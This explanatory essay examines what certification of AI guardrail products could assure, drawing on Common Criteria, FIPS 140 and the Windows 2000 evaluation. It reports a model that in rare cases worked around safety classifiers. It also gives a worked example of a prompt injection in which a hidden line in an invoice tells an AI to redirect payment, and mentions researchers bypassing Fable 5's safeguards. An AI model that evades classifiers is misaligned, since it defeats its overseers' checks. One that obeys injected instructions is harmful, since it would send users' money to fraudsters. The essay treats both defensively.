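# What third-party certification of AI guardrail products could and could not assure

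## Guardrail products and how product certification works

A guardrail is a component, separate from an AI model, that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or attempted actions and can block, alter or flag them. Companies that build applications on large language models (systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text in response to a prompt) install guardrails to stop users from extracting dangerous instructions, prevent leaks of personal data, and catch attempts to hijack the application. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a named product meets named requirements. Governments have certified computer security products since the 1980s, and two of their schemes, Common Criteria and FIPS 140, supply most of the terms that a guardrail scheme would need. Certificates appeal to buyers because they can rarely judge a guardrail by looking at it, but it is harder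 to determine what a certificate could accurately assure, which depends on how the products work.

### One prompt through a guarded application

Suppose a manufacturing firm uses an AI assistant in its accounts department. An employee attaches a supplier's invoice and asks the assistant to check it against the purchase order and pay it if the amounts match. But a fraudster has added an instruction to the invoice, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to send the money to a different account. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the instruction is in material the model processes, not in the user's message.

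The employee's harmless message reaches the input filter first and passes. The filter can catch the hidden line only if it scans attachments as well as typed text, which only some products do. An attack caught here never reaches the main model, which also saves the cost of running it, as the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis points out in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

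If the line gets through, the model may follow it and issue a tool call, a structured request to outside software, here the firm's payment system. Before the request is carried out, a tool-call check tests it against rules, such as whether the receiving account is on file for this supplier and whether the amount is below the limit for automatic payment. The check can stop the payment or hold it for a person to approve. The payment system's response could also carry hostile text, and some guardrails scan it too.

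The output filter comes last. It scans the model's reply before the employee sees it and might, for example, mask a bank account number. It matters because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. It can also slow the reply, since the application may have to hold back the text until the filter has finished. Many applications run only part of this chain. Artificial Analysis notes that some screen only the input and others only the output.

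The model itself can cause trouble, as can a user or a forged document. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in September 2026 that its internal monitoring had caught rare cases of its model Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers.

A single filter often contains several parts. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's guardrail system, which runs three kinds of detector in parallel. Classification detectors assign a passage to a category such as violence or self-harm. Extractors pick out fragments such as names and phone numbers. Comparison detectors match the text against reference documents to find leaked or copyrighted passages. A separate policy manager then applies the customer's rules to the findings, which may call for masking the text or showing a warning. A laboratory could therefore measure every detector carefully and still learn little about what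 a particular customer's installation does with the results.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most guardrails rely on a safety classifier, a model that scores content against a written policy. The classifier usually outputs a number, for instance between 0 and 1, that rises as the content looks more like a violation, though some classifiers output a severity grade or a yes or no instead. Someone picks a threshold, and the guardrail blocks content that scores at or above it and passes the rest.

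Acceptable and unacceptable content overlap in their scores. A novelist's question about poisons can score higher than a carefully worded request from a poisoner. Any threshold therefore produces two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of policy-breaking content that the guardrail lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable content that it wrongly blocks. Writing *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold:

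- miss rate = P(*s* < *t*, given that the content breaks the policy)
- false-block rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given that the content is acceptable)

Benchmarks often report the complements. Recall is one minus the miss rate, and specificity is one minus the false-block rate. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, as in this table for an invented classifier:

| Threshold | Misses per 100 violating prompts | False blocks per 100 acceptable prompts |
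| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same classifier. A vendor could truthfully advertise either a 3% miss rate or a 1% false-block rate, but no customer can have both at once. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Artificial Analysis suggests permissive settings for consumer chat and creative tools, where over-blocking drives people away, and restrictive settings for clinical tools and child safety, where one miss may be unacceptable.

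The share of blocks that are mistakes also depends on the mix of traffic. In ToxicChat, a public test set of real prompts to a chatbot, roughly 7% of prompts are toxic. Given 10,000 prompts with that mix and a threshold of 0.5, the invented classifier blocks 630 of the 700 toxic prompts and 465 of the 9,300 others, so more than four in ten blocks are mistakes. In an office application where one prompt in a thousand breaks the policy, the same error rates give 9 correct blocks and about 500 wrong ones per 10,000 prompts, and staff would probably switch the classifier off.

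Both rates also depend on the guardrail's policy, and policies differ between products. Mozilla.ai's *Guardrails*, the catalogue for a software library that connects to many of these products, lists content-safety classifiers built on 12, 13, 14 and 22 categories of harm, and others that apply whatever policy the customer writes. A prompt that one product should block can therefore fall outside another's policy. According to Artificial Analysis, the field has no common standard for evaluating such models.

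### What is on the market

Open-weight classifiers are models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Current ones include Meta's Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The last two take a policy at run time, so their error rates depend partly on what the customer writes. Open weights make testing easier because a laboratory can keep an exact version of the model, but the customer can retrain the model afterwards.

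With a cloud filtering service, the customer sends text to the provider's servers and gets back a verdict. The large services are Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Google Cloud's Model Armor. The provider controls the software and can update it centrally.

AI firewalls sit in the network path between users and an application, or between an application and its model. Cloudflare, Akamai, F5 and Fortinet sell them. Guardrail product categories overlap, and Check Point AI Guardrails, which screens prompts, outputs, tool calls and tool responses through a programming interface, would fit in more than one. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a product directory, listed 17 tools in November 2026, of which 5 had an open-source edition. The available products change quickly. Check Point's product was until recently Lakera Guard, F5's came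 from CalypsoAI, and the developers of the open-source LLM Guard archived it in July 2026, stating that they no longer maintain it.

### One model, two products

Model developers also build guardrails into their own services, where a classifier's performance can have very large commercial and political consequences. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos.

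Fable 5, part of the previous generation, came out on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

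Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably benign, so that harmful requests are less likely to get through. It calls this band of requests a safety margin. At launch, the margin for biology covered nearly the whole subject. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks (cases where the system hands the request to a less capable model) dropped by about 85%. This figure includes correct fallbacks, so it shows that the false-block rate fell but not by how much.

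These safeguards change what a test of the product measures. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that the safeguards diverted to the older Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the gap may not be due entirely to the safeguards. A score for the model without safeguards would describe a product the public cannot buy, and a score with them goes out of date when the classifier changes, which happened at least twice in Fable 5's first two months.

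Anthropic writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new versions of the cybersecurity safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This vendor's summary of a government test does not include a requirement that the safeguards met or a miss rate. A certificate would have to include something of that kind, and producing a certificate takes several organisations.

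### Who does what in certification

A standards body writes the requirements. For Common Criteria, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do this with a group of national security agencies. For FIPS 140, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does it. The vendor chooses which requirements to claim, prepares the evidence and usually pays. A testing laboratory examines the product and reports its findings. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues or refuses the certificate. An accreditor checks that laboratories and certification bodies are competent and impartial, normally against ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products. The buyer reads the certificate and decides whether it fits the purpose.

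Common Criteria has its own names for some of these parties. The laboratory's staff are "evaluators", who give a pass or fail verdict and explain it in an evaluation technical report. The "evaluation authority", often a government agency such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, receives that report and oversees the scheme. Buyers are "risk owners", and Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) calls meeting their needs the fundamental purpose of evaluation. Confusingly, the same document uses "accreditor" for the official who approves a whole system for operation.

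Buyers may mistake several other vendor documents for a product certificate. A test report records what a laboratory did to a sample and what happened. It may not say whether the sample passed, it does not have to be reviewed by a second organisation, and a vendor who commissioned it may be free to withhold it if the results are poor. A management-system audit examines the company. An auditor who certifies a firm to ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) or ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) has checked that the firm has procedures for handling risk and follows them. The certificate comes from an independent body, but a firm can hold one while selling a classifier that misses half of what it should catch. In a self-declaration, the vendor states on its own authority that the product meets a standard. Self-declarations have legal force in some markets (manufacturers of many goods sold in the European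 Union apply the CE mark this way), but they do not always require anyone outside the vendor to examine the product.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. It grew out of separate American, European and Canadian schemes, the best known being the US Defense Department's 1983 "Orange Book". Governments merged them in the 1990s so that vendors would not have to repeat the evaluation in each country, and ISO adopted the result in 1999. The current edition of Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), revises the terminology and corrects mistakes but keeps the general model from the 2022 edition.

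*Developer intro to CC* (2024), by the laboratory atsec, describes the standard as a common structure and language for expressing security requirements, with a catalogue of standard components to choose from. The standard does not list features that a secure product must have. It relies mainly on three documents or definitions.

The target of evaluation is exactly what is examined, which may be a whole product, part of one, or several together. For a guardrail, it could be version 3.1 of a classifier and the code that applies the threshold, but not the dashboard where customers edit their policies. The Common Criteria permits this but warns that evaluating part of a product "should not be misrepresented as the evaluation of the entire IT product". The instructions for an evaluated product are also expected to allow fewer settings than the general manual, because some settings could prevent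 the product from meeting its requirements. The product must meet those requirements in every configuration the instructions allow. A guardrail with adjustable thresholds and a free-text policy field has an enormous number of possible configurations.

The security target is the document in which the vendor sets out its claims about the product, the threats the product is meant to counter, and the assumptions made about its surroundings. For a guardrail, one assumption might be that the application sends all its traffic through the filter. If a developer later adds a route that bypasses the filter, the evaluation no longer applies to that installation.

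A protection profile states requirements for a class of products, independent of any one vendor's design. Groups of buyers can write one to tell vendors what they want. If a profile requires "exact conformance", a vendor's security target may include only requirements from the profile, which makes rival products easier to compare.

Under the standard, a safeguard is sufficient if it would counter the threats when working as the vendor claims, and correct if it does work as claimed. Evaluators assess sufficiency by analysing the security target, then examine the product itself for correctness. The distinction applies well to guardrails, because a filter could apply its policy faithfully while the policy omits an important attack. Correctness is harder to judge for a classifier than for an access control. An access control either keeps an unauthorised user out of a file or fails to, but a classifier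 is correct at some rate on a particular body of content, so someone must set the required rate and choose the test content before evaluators can give a pass-or-fail verdict.

Evaluation assurance levels, numbered 1 to 7, grade how thoroughly the evaluators looked. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines them:

| Level | Official name | Main evidence at this level | Attacker the product must resist |
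| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against a specification; search for publicly known weaknesses | Basic |
| 2 | Structurally tested | Basic design information; vendor's own test results | Basic |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; controls on the development environment | Basic |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
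| 5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions; well-structured internals | Moderate |
| 6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies | High |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | Extensive formal analysis | High |

The attacker column refers to "attack potential", an estimate of the effort an attack takes, based on expertise, resources, motivation and the window of opportunity. A product can pass with a weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit, which the standard calls a residual vulnerability. According to the document, level 4 is the highest level likely to be economic for an existing product line. Level 7 is practical only for products with a narrow function that suits mathematical analysis. A plus sign, as in "EAL4+", means the vendor added requirements beyond the standard package.

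A higher assurance level gives stronger grounds for believing that a product does what its security target claims, but it does not mean the product is more secure, because those claims may be modest. ISO/IEC cautions that unsuitable methods or irrelevant properties can make an evaluation's results meaningless, and advises purchasers to check what the evaluators examined and how.

### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and stores keys. NIST issued the first version in 1994 and set up a joint validation programme with Canada's Communications Security Establishment in 1995. The current version, FIPS 140-3, dates from 2019 and takes its requirements largely from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information must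 use validated modules, so vendors have a strong reason to apply. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the joint programme reviews their reports and issues the certificates.

The scope is much narrower than that of Common Criteria. The vendor draws a boundary around the module, and validation covers only what lies inside it, so a messaging application that calls a validated encryption library is not itself validated. Level 1, the lowest of four security levels, requires approved algorithms but no physical protection beyond production-grade parts, so an ordinary software library can reach it. Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as seals that show when someone has opened the case. At level 3 the module must respond to tampering, for example by erasing its keys, and level 4 adds protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages. Many modules also offer algorithms that NIST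 has not approved. Their validation holds only in the approved mode, in which the module uses only approved security functions, and whoever installs the module must configure it that way.

In part of FIPS testing, a laboratory compares a module's output with a known correct answer. This works for AES, the standard US encryption algorithm, because a given key and block of data have exactly one correct output. Guardrail tests instead rely on labels that people have assigned to examples, under a policy that other people may disagree with.

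## What Common Criteria and FIPS certificates say they cover

A Common Criteria or FIPS 140 certificate is short, and most of the limits on what it covers are in the longer documents that accompany it. The documents for Microsoft's Windows 2000 are worth reading closely because they are public and detailed, and because security specialists argued openly about what the certificate meant.

### Windows 2000 at level EAL4

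The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US Common Criteria scheme, certified Windows 2000 at EAL4 in October 2002, with an added requirement that Microsoft have a systematic way of fixing security flaws. The effort took three years and cost Microsoft millions of dollars, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Microsoft (2002) announced that the certificate covered a broader set of real-world scenarios than any other operating system's had, including virtual private networks and single sign-on.

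NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes substantial testing by a laboratory belonging to Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a US government contractor. The laboratory's staff installed Windows in five roles, from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller (the server that manages accounts for a network), and ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite in each. They ran each manual test in only one role. They also wrote their own tests, partly to cover areas where they thought Microsoft's were missing or weak.

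They measured Windows against the *Controlled Access Protection Profile*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in 1999 and derived from requirements dating to 1985. A conforming operating system must identify its users, let them control who can open their files, keep a log of security events, and clear old data from memory before another user gets it. In the profile, NSA described this as enough protection for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that faces accidental or casual attempts to breach security. NSA did not intend the profile for places that face determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers. The profile also had no requirements specific to networks.

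Microsoft claimed more than the profile demanded. The profile asks for EAL3 and names no threats, whereas SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) lists nine threats and adds functions such as file encryption and protected traffic between machines. (SAIC prepared this document for Microsoft, and SAIC's laboratory then evaluated the product against it.) But the target kept the profile's assumptions about the surroundings. An organisation that wanted to run Windows 2000 as evaluated had to meet these conditions:

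| Subject | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Edition | Professional, Server or Advanced Server |
| Patches | Service Pack 3 and one named hotfix |
| Hardware | One of eight named Compaq and Dell product lines |
| Services outside the evaluation | E-mail, certificate authority, web-based applications, firewall |
| Network | Every connected system under the same management and the same security policy |
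| Premises | Computers and peripherals inside facilities with controlled access |
| Administrators | Competent; not careless, wilfully negligent or hostile; follow the documentation |
| Users | Cooperate, in a benign environment |

Buyers also had to configure the system correctly. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* describes separate guides for administrators, users and secure installation.

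Ordinary use broke several of these conditions at once. An office with an internet connection exchanged data with computers it did not manage, and a company that ran its website on Windows 2000 depended on software the evaluation had left out. Strictly speaking, even the next security patch took a machine out of the evaluated configuration, so administrators had to choose between the version NIAP had certified and one with newer fixes.

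The documents also disagree about whether users will cooperate. The security target assumes they will, but NIAP's report warns that they may try to bypass the controls. A buyer who read only one of the two could misjudge whether the certificate covered a dishonest employee.

An appendix to NIAP's report records two decisions about what "conformant" meant. Read literally, the profile required Windows to be able both to record only selected events in the security log and to search a full log afterwards. Windows offered only the search. NIAP decided that either was meant to be enough, but that the standard's format had provided no way to write "or". The profile also required a check that the underlying hardware worked as the software assumed. Microsoft and SAIC argued that this did not apply, because they had included the hardware in the target of evaluation, so there was nothing underneath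 it to check. After considerable discussion, NIAP agreed. Both decisions are defensible, and NIAP published them, but someone who sees only the word "conformant" would not know about either.

The limits were easy to find. Two days after Microsoft's announcement, The Register (2002) pointed readers to the assumptions about connected systems.

### Shapiro's critique and a reply

The best-known criticism of the certificate is Jonathan Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that experts had for years called Windows security hopelessly inadequate, and that a rigorous government certification now confirmed it.

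Shapiro distinguishes between a product's requirements and the confidence that it meets them. Suppose a customer needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could write software that very reliably paints it red and get an EAL4 certificate for that. The certificate would be accurate, but the software would be useless to this customer. According to Shapiro, Windows 2000 had earned a respectable level of confidence that it met a weak set of requirements.

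To show how weak the profile was, Shapiro translated its scope into advice not to connect the machine to the internet, run e-mail, or install software from a developer the customer doesn't completely trust. The advice about the internet follows directly from the assumption that one organisation manages the whole network. The advice about software is less well supported. NSA had written that the profile does not fully address malicious "system development", which most naturally refers to the people who build the operating system, and Shapiro extended it to any software a customer might install later.

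Shapiro conceded that Microsoft may have had no better option, since he considered this the most complete operating system profile then standardised. He thought commercial Unix-type systems such as Linux were in the same position. He also had a stake in the comparison, because he was helping to build EROS, a research operating system he expected to eventually reach EAL7.

Shapiro also complained that EAL4 measures paperwork, and claimed that evaluators at that level need not examine the software at all. A blog post, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), showed from the official evaluation method that this claim was false. EAL4 evaluators had to examine a subset of the code. They chose the sample themselves, taking the design's complexity into account, and if it raised concerns they were supposed to keep sampling until they were satisfied. They also visited the developer's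 site to check that staff followed the documented procedures. Microsoft's announcement overstated the evaluation by crediting SAIC with "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level", when EAL4 required evaluators to examine only a sample of the code.

The reply agreed that the profile's requirements were too weak for a machine on the internet and asked who had ever said otherwise. Microsoft had not claimed outright that they were adequate, but a customer could easily have taken "real-world scenarios" to include the internet. The post advised customers to ignore the headline level, open the security target and check its list of functions against their own needs. This is sound advice for a government department with security engineers, but a small firm would struggle to follow it. As Shapiro had pointed out, most customers lack the expertise to work out their requirements, which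 is why they need profiles written by experts.

In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list discussion from November 2002, Shapiro (2002) defended his statement that EAL4 was nowhere near good enough for serious commercial use. Adam Shostack, another participant, had objected that companies considered it good enough for serious deployment. Shapiro agreed that they did, but answered that attackers routinely broke into such systems. Both could be right, because companies can accept systems that attackers later break into.

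### What an assurance level measures

The official name of EAL4, "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", describes the work of developers and evaluators, and could apply to a product whether the protection it offers is strong or weak. Microsoft's *Overview* of the Windows 2000 certification likewise presented the assurance levels as degrees of confidence.

A guardrail could have high assurance and still offer weak protection. Suppose a vendor claims only that its filter blocks messages containing any of fifty listed words. The vendor could plausibly aim for EAL7, because word matching is narrow and exact enough to suit mathematical proof. Anyone could still get past the filter by misspelling a word. A classifier that caught most prompt injections would protect customers far better, but its vendor would have trouble proving anything about it at the higher levels, because nobody can write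 an exact specification of a prompt injection.

The levels are somewhat related to strength, since the higher ones assume a more capable attacker. In 2002, evaluators at EAL4 had to show that the product resisted attackers with "low attack potential". They searched for weaknesses in the functions listed in the security target, under the assumptions it made. E-mail services were outside the evaluation, so the search did not cover a virus that arrived by e-mail, however carefully SAIC worked.

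The wording made this harder to see. The evaluation method described EAL4 as giving "a moderate to high level of assurance", but the same passage required resistance only to low-potential attackers. A hurried reader could conclude that the product was moderately to highly secure. NSA likewise described its profile as suited to "a moderate level of risk". Shapiro called the word "moderate" very unfortunate. He thought the people who ran Common Criteria had slightly exaggerated the effectiveness of each level because they feared vendors would see assurance as impossibly difficult.

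### A FIPS certificate and its caveats

FIPS 140 certificates state some of their own limits. NIST's *Certificate #2351* covers the boot manager, the small program that starts the operating system, in Windows 8.1 and many related products, including the Surface Pro 3 tablet. NIST's *Certificate #2356* covers a cryptographic library in the Windows kernel for the same family of products. A customer who hears that "Windows is FIPS validated" should ask which module was validated, and in which edition.

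The entry for the boot manager lists an overall security level of 1, the lowest. The exceptions are physical security, which does not apply because the module is software, and design assurance, which is rated at level 2. A caveat limits the validation to the module "when operated in FIPS mode". The status is "historical" because the certificate has expired. Federal agencies should not choose a historical module for a new system, but they can accept the risk of keeping one they already use.

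Both certificates were issued under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. Certificates under FIPS 140-3 have much the same layout but refer to "approved mode". The details are in the module's security policy, a public document that the vendor writes and the validation programme reviews. It defines the module's boundary, lists which services inside it use approved algorithms and which do not, and gives the steps for installing the module and putting it into approved mode. FIPS 140-3 requires the module to indicate when a service is using an approved function, so an application can check this rather than rely on correct configuration.

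The security policy also lists the tested operating environments, which are the combinations of operating system and hardware on which the laboratory ran the module. Vendors may add other "vendor affirmed" environments themselves, but the validation programme makes no statement about whether the module works correctly in them. A company that runs a validated library on a newer processor or a different version of Linux may therefore be relying on the vendor's word, even though the certificate number is the same.

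Some certificates warn that there is no assurance of the minimum strength of the keys a module generates. A module makes encryption keys from random data, and some modules receive that data from the application that calls them. The laboratory cannot know how unpredictable a future customer's data will be. Such a module can pass every test of its algorithms and still produce keys that an attacker can guess. The certificate would still be accurate, because the defect would lie in the customer's application, outside the boundary.

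### Microsoft's advice on "FIPS mode"

The caveat about FIPS mode became awkward when Microsoft decided that most customers should not use it. Administrators can turn on FIPS mode across an organisation with a single Windows setting, "System cryptography: Use FIPS compliant algorithms". Microsoft used to recommend this setting in its security baselines, the sets of settings it publishes for customers to copy. It explained in an April 2014 blog post why it would stop, and its *Security baselines for Windows 8.1, Windows Server 2012 R2 and Internet Explorer* (2014) then removed the recommendation.

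One reason was compatibility. Many Windows programs use .NET, a Microsoft software framework that supplied both validated and unvalidated versions of the same algorithms. Blackshaw explains in *Microsoft no longer recommends "FIPS mode"* that the unvalidated versions had been available for longer, were more widely used and usually ran much faster. With the setting on, a program that called an unvalidated version could stop with an error.

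The setting could also switch off a useful protection. NIST had only recently approved a way to derive an encryption key from a password. Before that, according to *Whether to enable "System Cryptography"* (2014), organisations that followed the standard strictly could not store each computer's recovery password for BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, in a central directory, so they lost a convenient way to recover their own encrypted disks.

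The unvalidated code was not necessarily worse. Evans (2020), in *FIPs and .NET Core*, notes that an unvalidated implementation cannot count as FIPS compliant even if its output is identical to that of a validated one. How-To Geek argues that the setting makes a computer slower, less functional and arguably less secure, since it blocks newer encryption schemes that have not yet been validated. But a validated module must also test itself and handle its keys properly, and two programs with identical output can differ in both respects. Still, Microsoft judged that for a company with no legal duty to use validated modules, the benefit did not justify the disruption.

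Turning the setting on did not guarantee that programs used only validated code, either. Evans, a Microsoft engineer helping a healthcare customer that had to comply, tested three versions of .NET:

| Version | Response to an unvalidated algorithm with the setting on |
| --- | --- |
| .NET Framework 4.7.2 | Raised an error, but read the setting only when the program started |
| .NET Framework 4.8 | Ignored the setting unless the developer also turned on a switch that Evans had not found documented |
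| .NET Core 3.1 | Raised no error |

Even .NET Core's built-in property for checking whether the setting was on returned the wrong value. Evans concluded that a developer could bypass the policy by accident, and that in .NET Core this would happen by default. His customer could have upgraded its software, left the setting on, and lost the enforcement without warning.

Microsoft's *Instructions for using SQL Server 2014 in the FIPS 140-2-compliant mode* notes that governments do not recognise or define the term "FIPS 140-2 compliant". The US and Canadian governments validate modules, but do not certify that customers use them correctly. In *a couple relevant blog posts were released monday*, sent to a mailing list for university security staff, Walker (2014) interpreted Microsoft's change of advice to mean that making a complete Windows system compliant is very hard, and that Microsoft did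 not want to imply it had done so.

Advice on the setting still conflicts. Evans recommends leaving it undefined unless a rule requires it. Microsoft's reference page, *System cryptography*, presents it as a way to ensure that devices use the most powerful algorithms available. STIG Viewer's *V-253466* (2026) shows that the US Defense Department's security guide for Windows 11 requires the setting to be on, and auditors must record a failure if it is off. The same entry warns that computers with the setting on cannot use encrypted or signed protocols with servers that do not support the approved algorithms.

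As a result, an ordinary business that follows Microsoft's general advice runs Windows outside the mode that certificates such as #2351 cover. A military office uses that mode and accepts the loss of compatibility. Both choices can be reasonable, but the business cannot cite the FIPS certificate as evidence about its own machines, and its staff may not realise this.

### From vendor-written claims to shared profiles

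In the early years of Common Criteria, a vendor could write a security target without any protection profile and choose which functions to claim. Two firewalls could hold EAL4 certificates that covered quite different security functions, so a buyer learned little about which was better by comparing their levels. Governments have since pushed vendors towards shared profiles. NIAP now accepts a product for evaluation only if it claims exact conformance to a NIAP-approved profile.

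A shared profile stops a vendor from choosing easy claims for itself, but if the profile is weak, every product that meets it gets a weak certificate. Windows 2000 conformed to a shared profile written by a government agency, but the profile's requirements came from 1985, before most organisations had internet connections. After Microsoft received its next certificates, for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quoted the same profile and the same assumption about a single management domain. By then the requirements were twenty years old.

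The current US profile for operating systems is better on this point. It lists attackers on the network as a threat. It still assumes that the user is not hostile, but notes that malicious software could act in the user's name.

Mutual recognition also became narrower. Common Criteria members accept each other's certificates under an international arrangement, which in 2002 covered evaluations up to EAL4. Under a new version signed in 2014, members fully recognise an evaluation if it follows a "collaborative" protection profile, which vendors, laboratories and government agencies from several countries write together. For other products, members recognise evaluations only up to EAL2. A vendor with an EAL4 certificate based on its own security target can still use it at home, but most other members need not accept the evidence above EAL2.

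The members wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce at a reasonable cost. At the higher levels, much depended on the evaluator's judgement, such as how much code to sample. A collaborative profile can instead specify the tests for its type of product. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria was meant to formalise uses of the standard that had developed since the previous version, and it added a part on how to specify evaluation methods and activities. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), certification schemes will stop accepting new exact-conformance evaluations under the old edition after 31 December 2026, although vendors can use old profiles with the new edition for another year.

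Shared profiles also have drawbacks. Someone has to write one for each type of product, and competing participants have to agree on it. Under exact conformance, evaluators do not assess a useful feature that the profile's writers did not foresee, even if customers depend on it. A profile for a fast-changing product such as a guardrail could be out of date before the first certificate under it appears.

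The European Union still allows vendors more freedom to define their own claims. Under the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), which has applied since February 2025 and replaces the separate national schemes, a vendor can submit its own security target or base it on a certified profile. EUCC certificates state one of two assurance levels, "substantial" or "high", depending on how demanding the evaluators' search for vulnerabilities was. The level gives a buyer more information about resistance to attack than an EAL number does, but only for the functions and operating environment described in the security target.

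EUCC also covers the period after the evaluation, which the Windows 2000 certificate handled poorly. Older certificates mainly described the version that the laboratory had examined. An EUCC certificate normally lasts no more than five years, and during that time the vendor must watch for new vulnerabilities and analyse how they affect the certified product. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

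There is little evidence on whether buyers read any of these documents. The 2004 reply to Shapiro criticized people for comparing products by assurance level alone, and Shostack saw companies treating EAL4 as good enough, but these are the impressions of two practitioners. The documents establish what the vendor promised, for which version and in what surroundings. They were finished before most customers had installed the certified version, so they cannot show whether the promise held. Checking that requires a record of the flaws later found in certified products.

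## How certified security products have failed, and what testing caught

Laboratories find many flaws before a product is certified, but outsiders rarely hear about them because the vendor fixes them and the laboratory's report stays confidential. Flaws that researchers find after certification make the news, so certification's failures are much better documented than its successes. Still, two US agencies have published figures on what testing catches, and these are the best evidence that certification does some good.

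### What testing caught

In October 2002, a NIST official gave an early tally of FIPS 140 test results, reported in Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT*. Of 164 cryptographic modules submitted by vendors, 80 had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management. Of 332 algorithm implementations, 88 had security flaws, and about two-thirds had documentation errors. Flaws remained common as vendors gained experience. According to a 2011 NIST handout, 61% of modules had security flaws that vendors corrected during testing. NIST reasoned that without the programme, a federal buyer would have had less than an even chance of getting correctly implemented cryptography.

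The 2011 figure comes from quarterly statistics that every testing laboratory submitted, so it is not based on hand-picked striking cases. But it counts flaws without measuring how serious they were. Some vendors may also have skipped their own checks because they knew a laboratory would do them, in which case the programme gets credit for catching mistakes it partly encouraged.

The main source on Common Criteria is *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit of the US scheme by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. Officials at NIAP told the auditors that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory found documentation flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated. Officials at six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluations had improved how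 they developed software. In GAO's survey of federal agencies, 15 of 18 reported some benefit from evaluated products, and 11 said that having such products available had helped them decide what to buy.

Ten of the 18 agencies also complained that products on the evaluated list were not the latest versions, and seven could not find a product they needed. GAO noted that when evaluators found a flaw, the vendor could remove the affected feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. A customer might then buy a certified product that still contained the flaw.

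GAO's most serious finding was that NIAP had never measured whether its evaluations worked. The laboratories had records of what they found and what vendors fixed, but NIAP had not collected them because the laboratories had nondisclosure agreements with vendors. The average of two or three fixes is therefore an estimate by the officials in charge. GAO recommended publishing summary figures, which would not have to identify any vendor. The Defense Department agreed and said NIAP had begun looking into it. A guardrail scheme could avoid this problem by requiring laboratories to report such figures from the start.

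### Flaws that evaluators missed

*ROCA* (2017), by the CRoCS research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, describes a flaw in a software library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key is safe only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers used to make it. To save time, Infineon's library chose primes with a particular structure, which made them much easier to find from the public half of the key. Breaking a common 2048-bit key cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing at 2017 prices. Other manufacturers had built the chips into identity cards, login tokens and laptops, and the group had already confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys.

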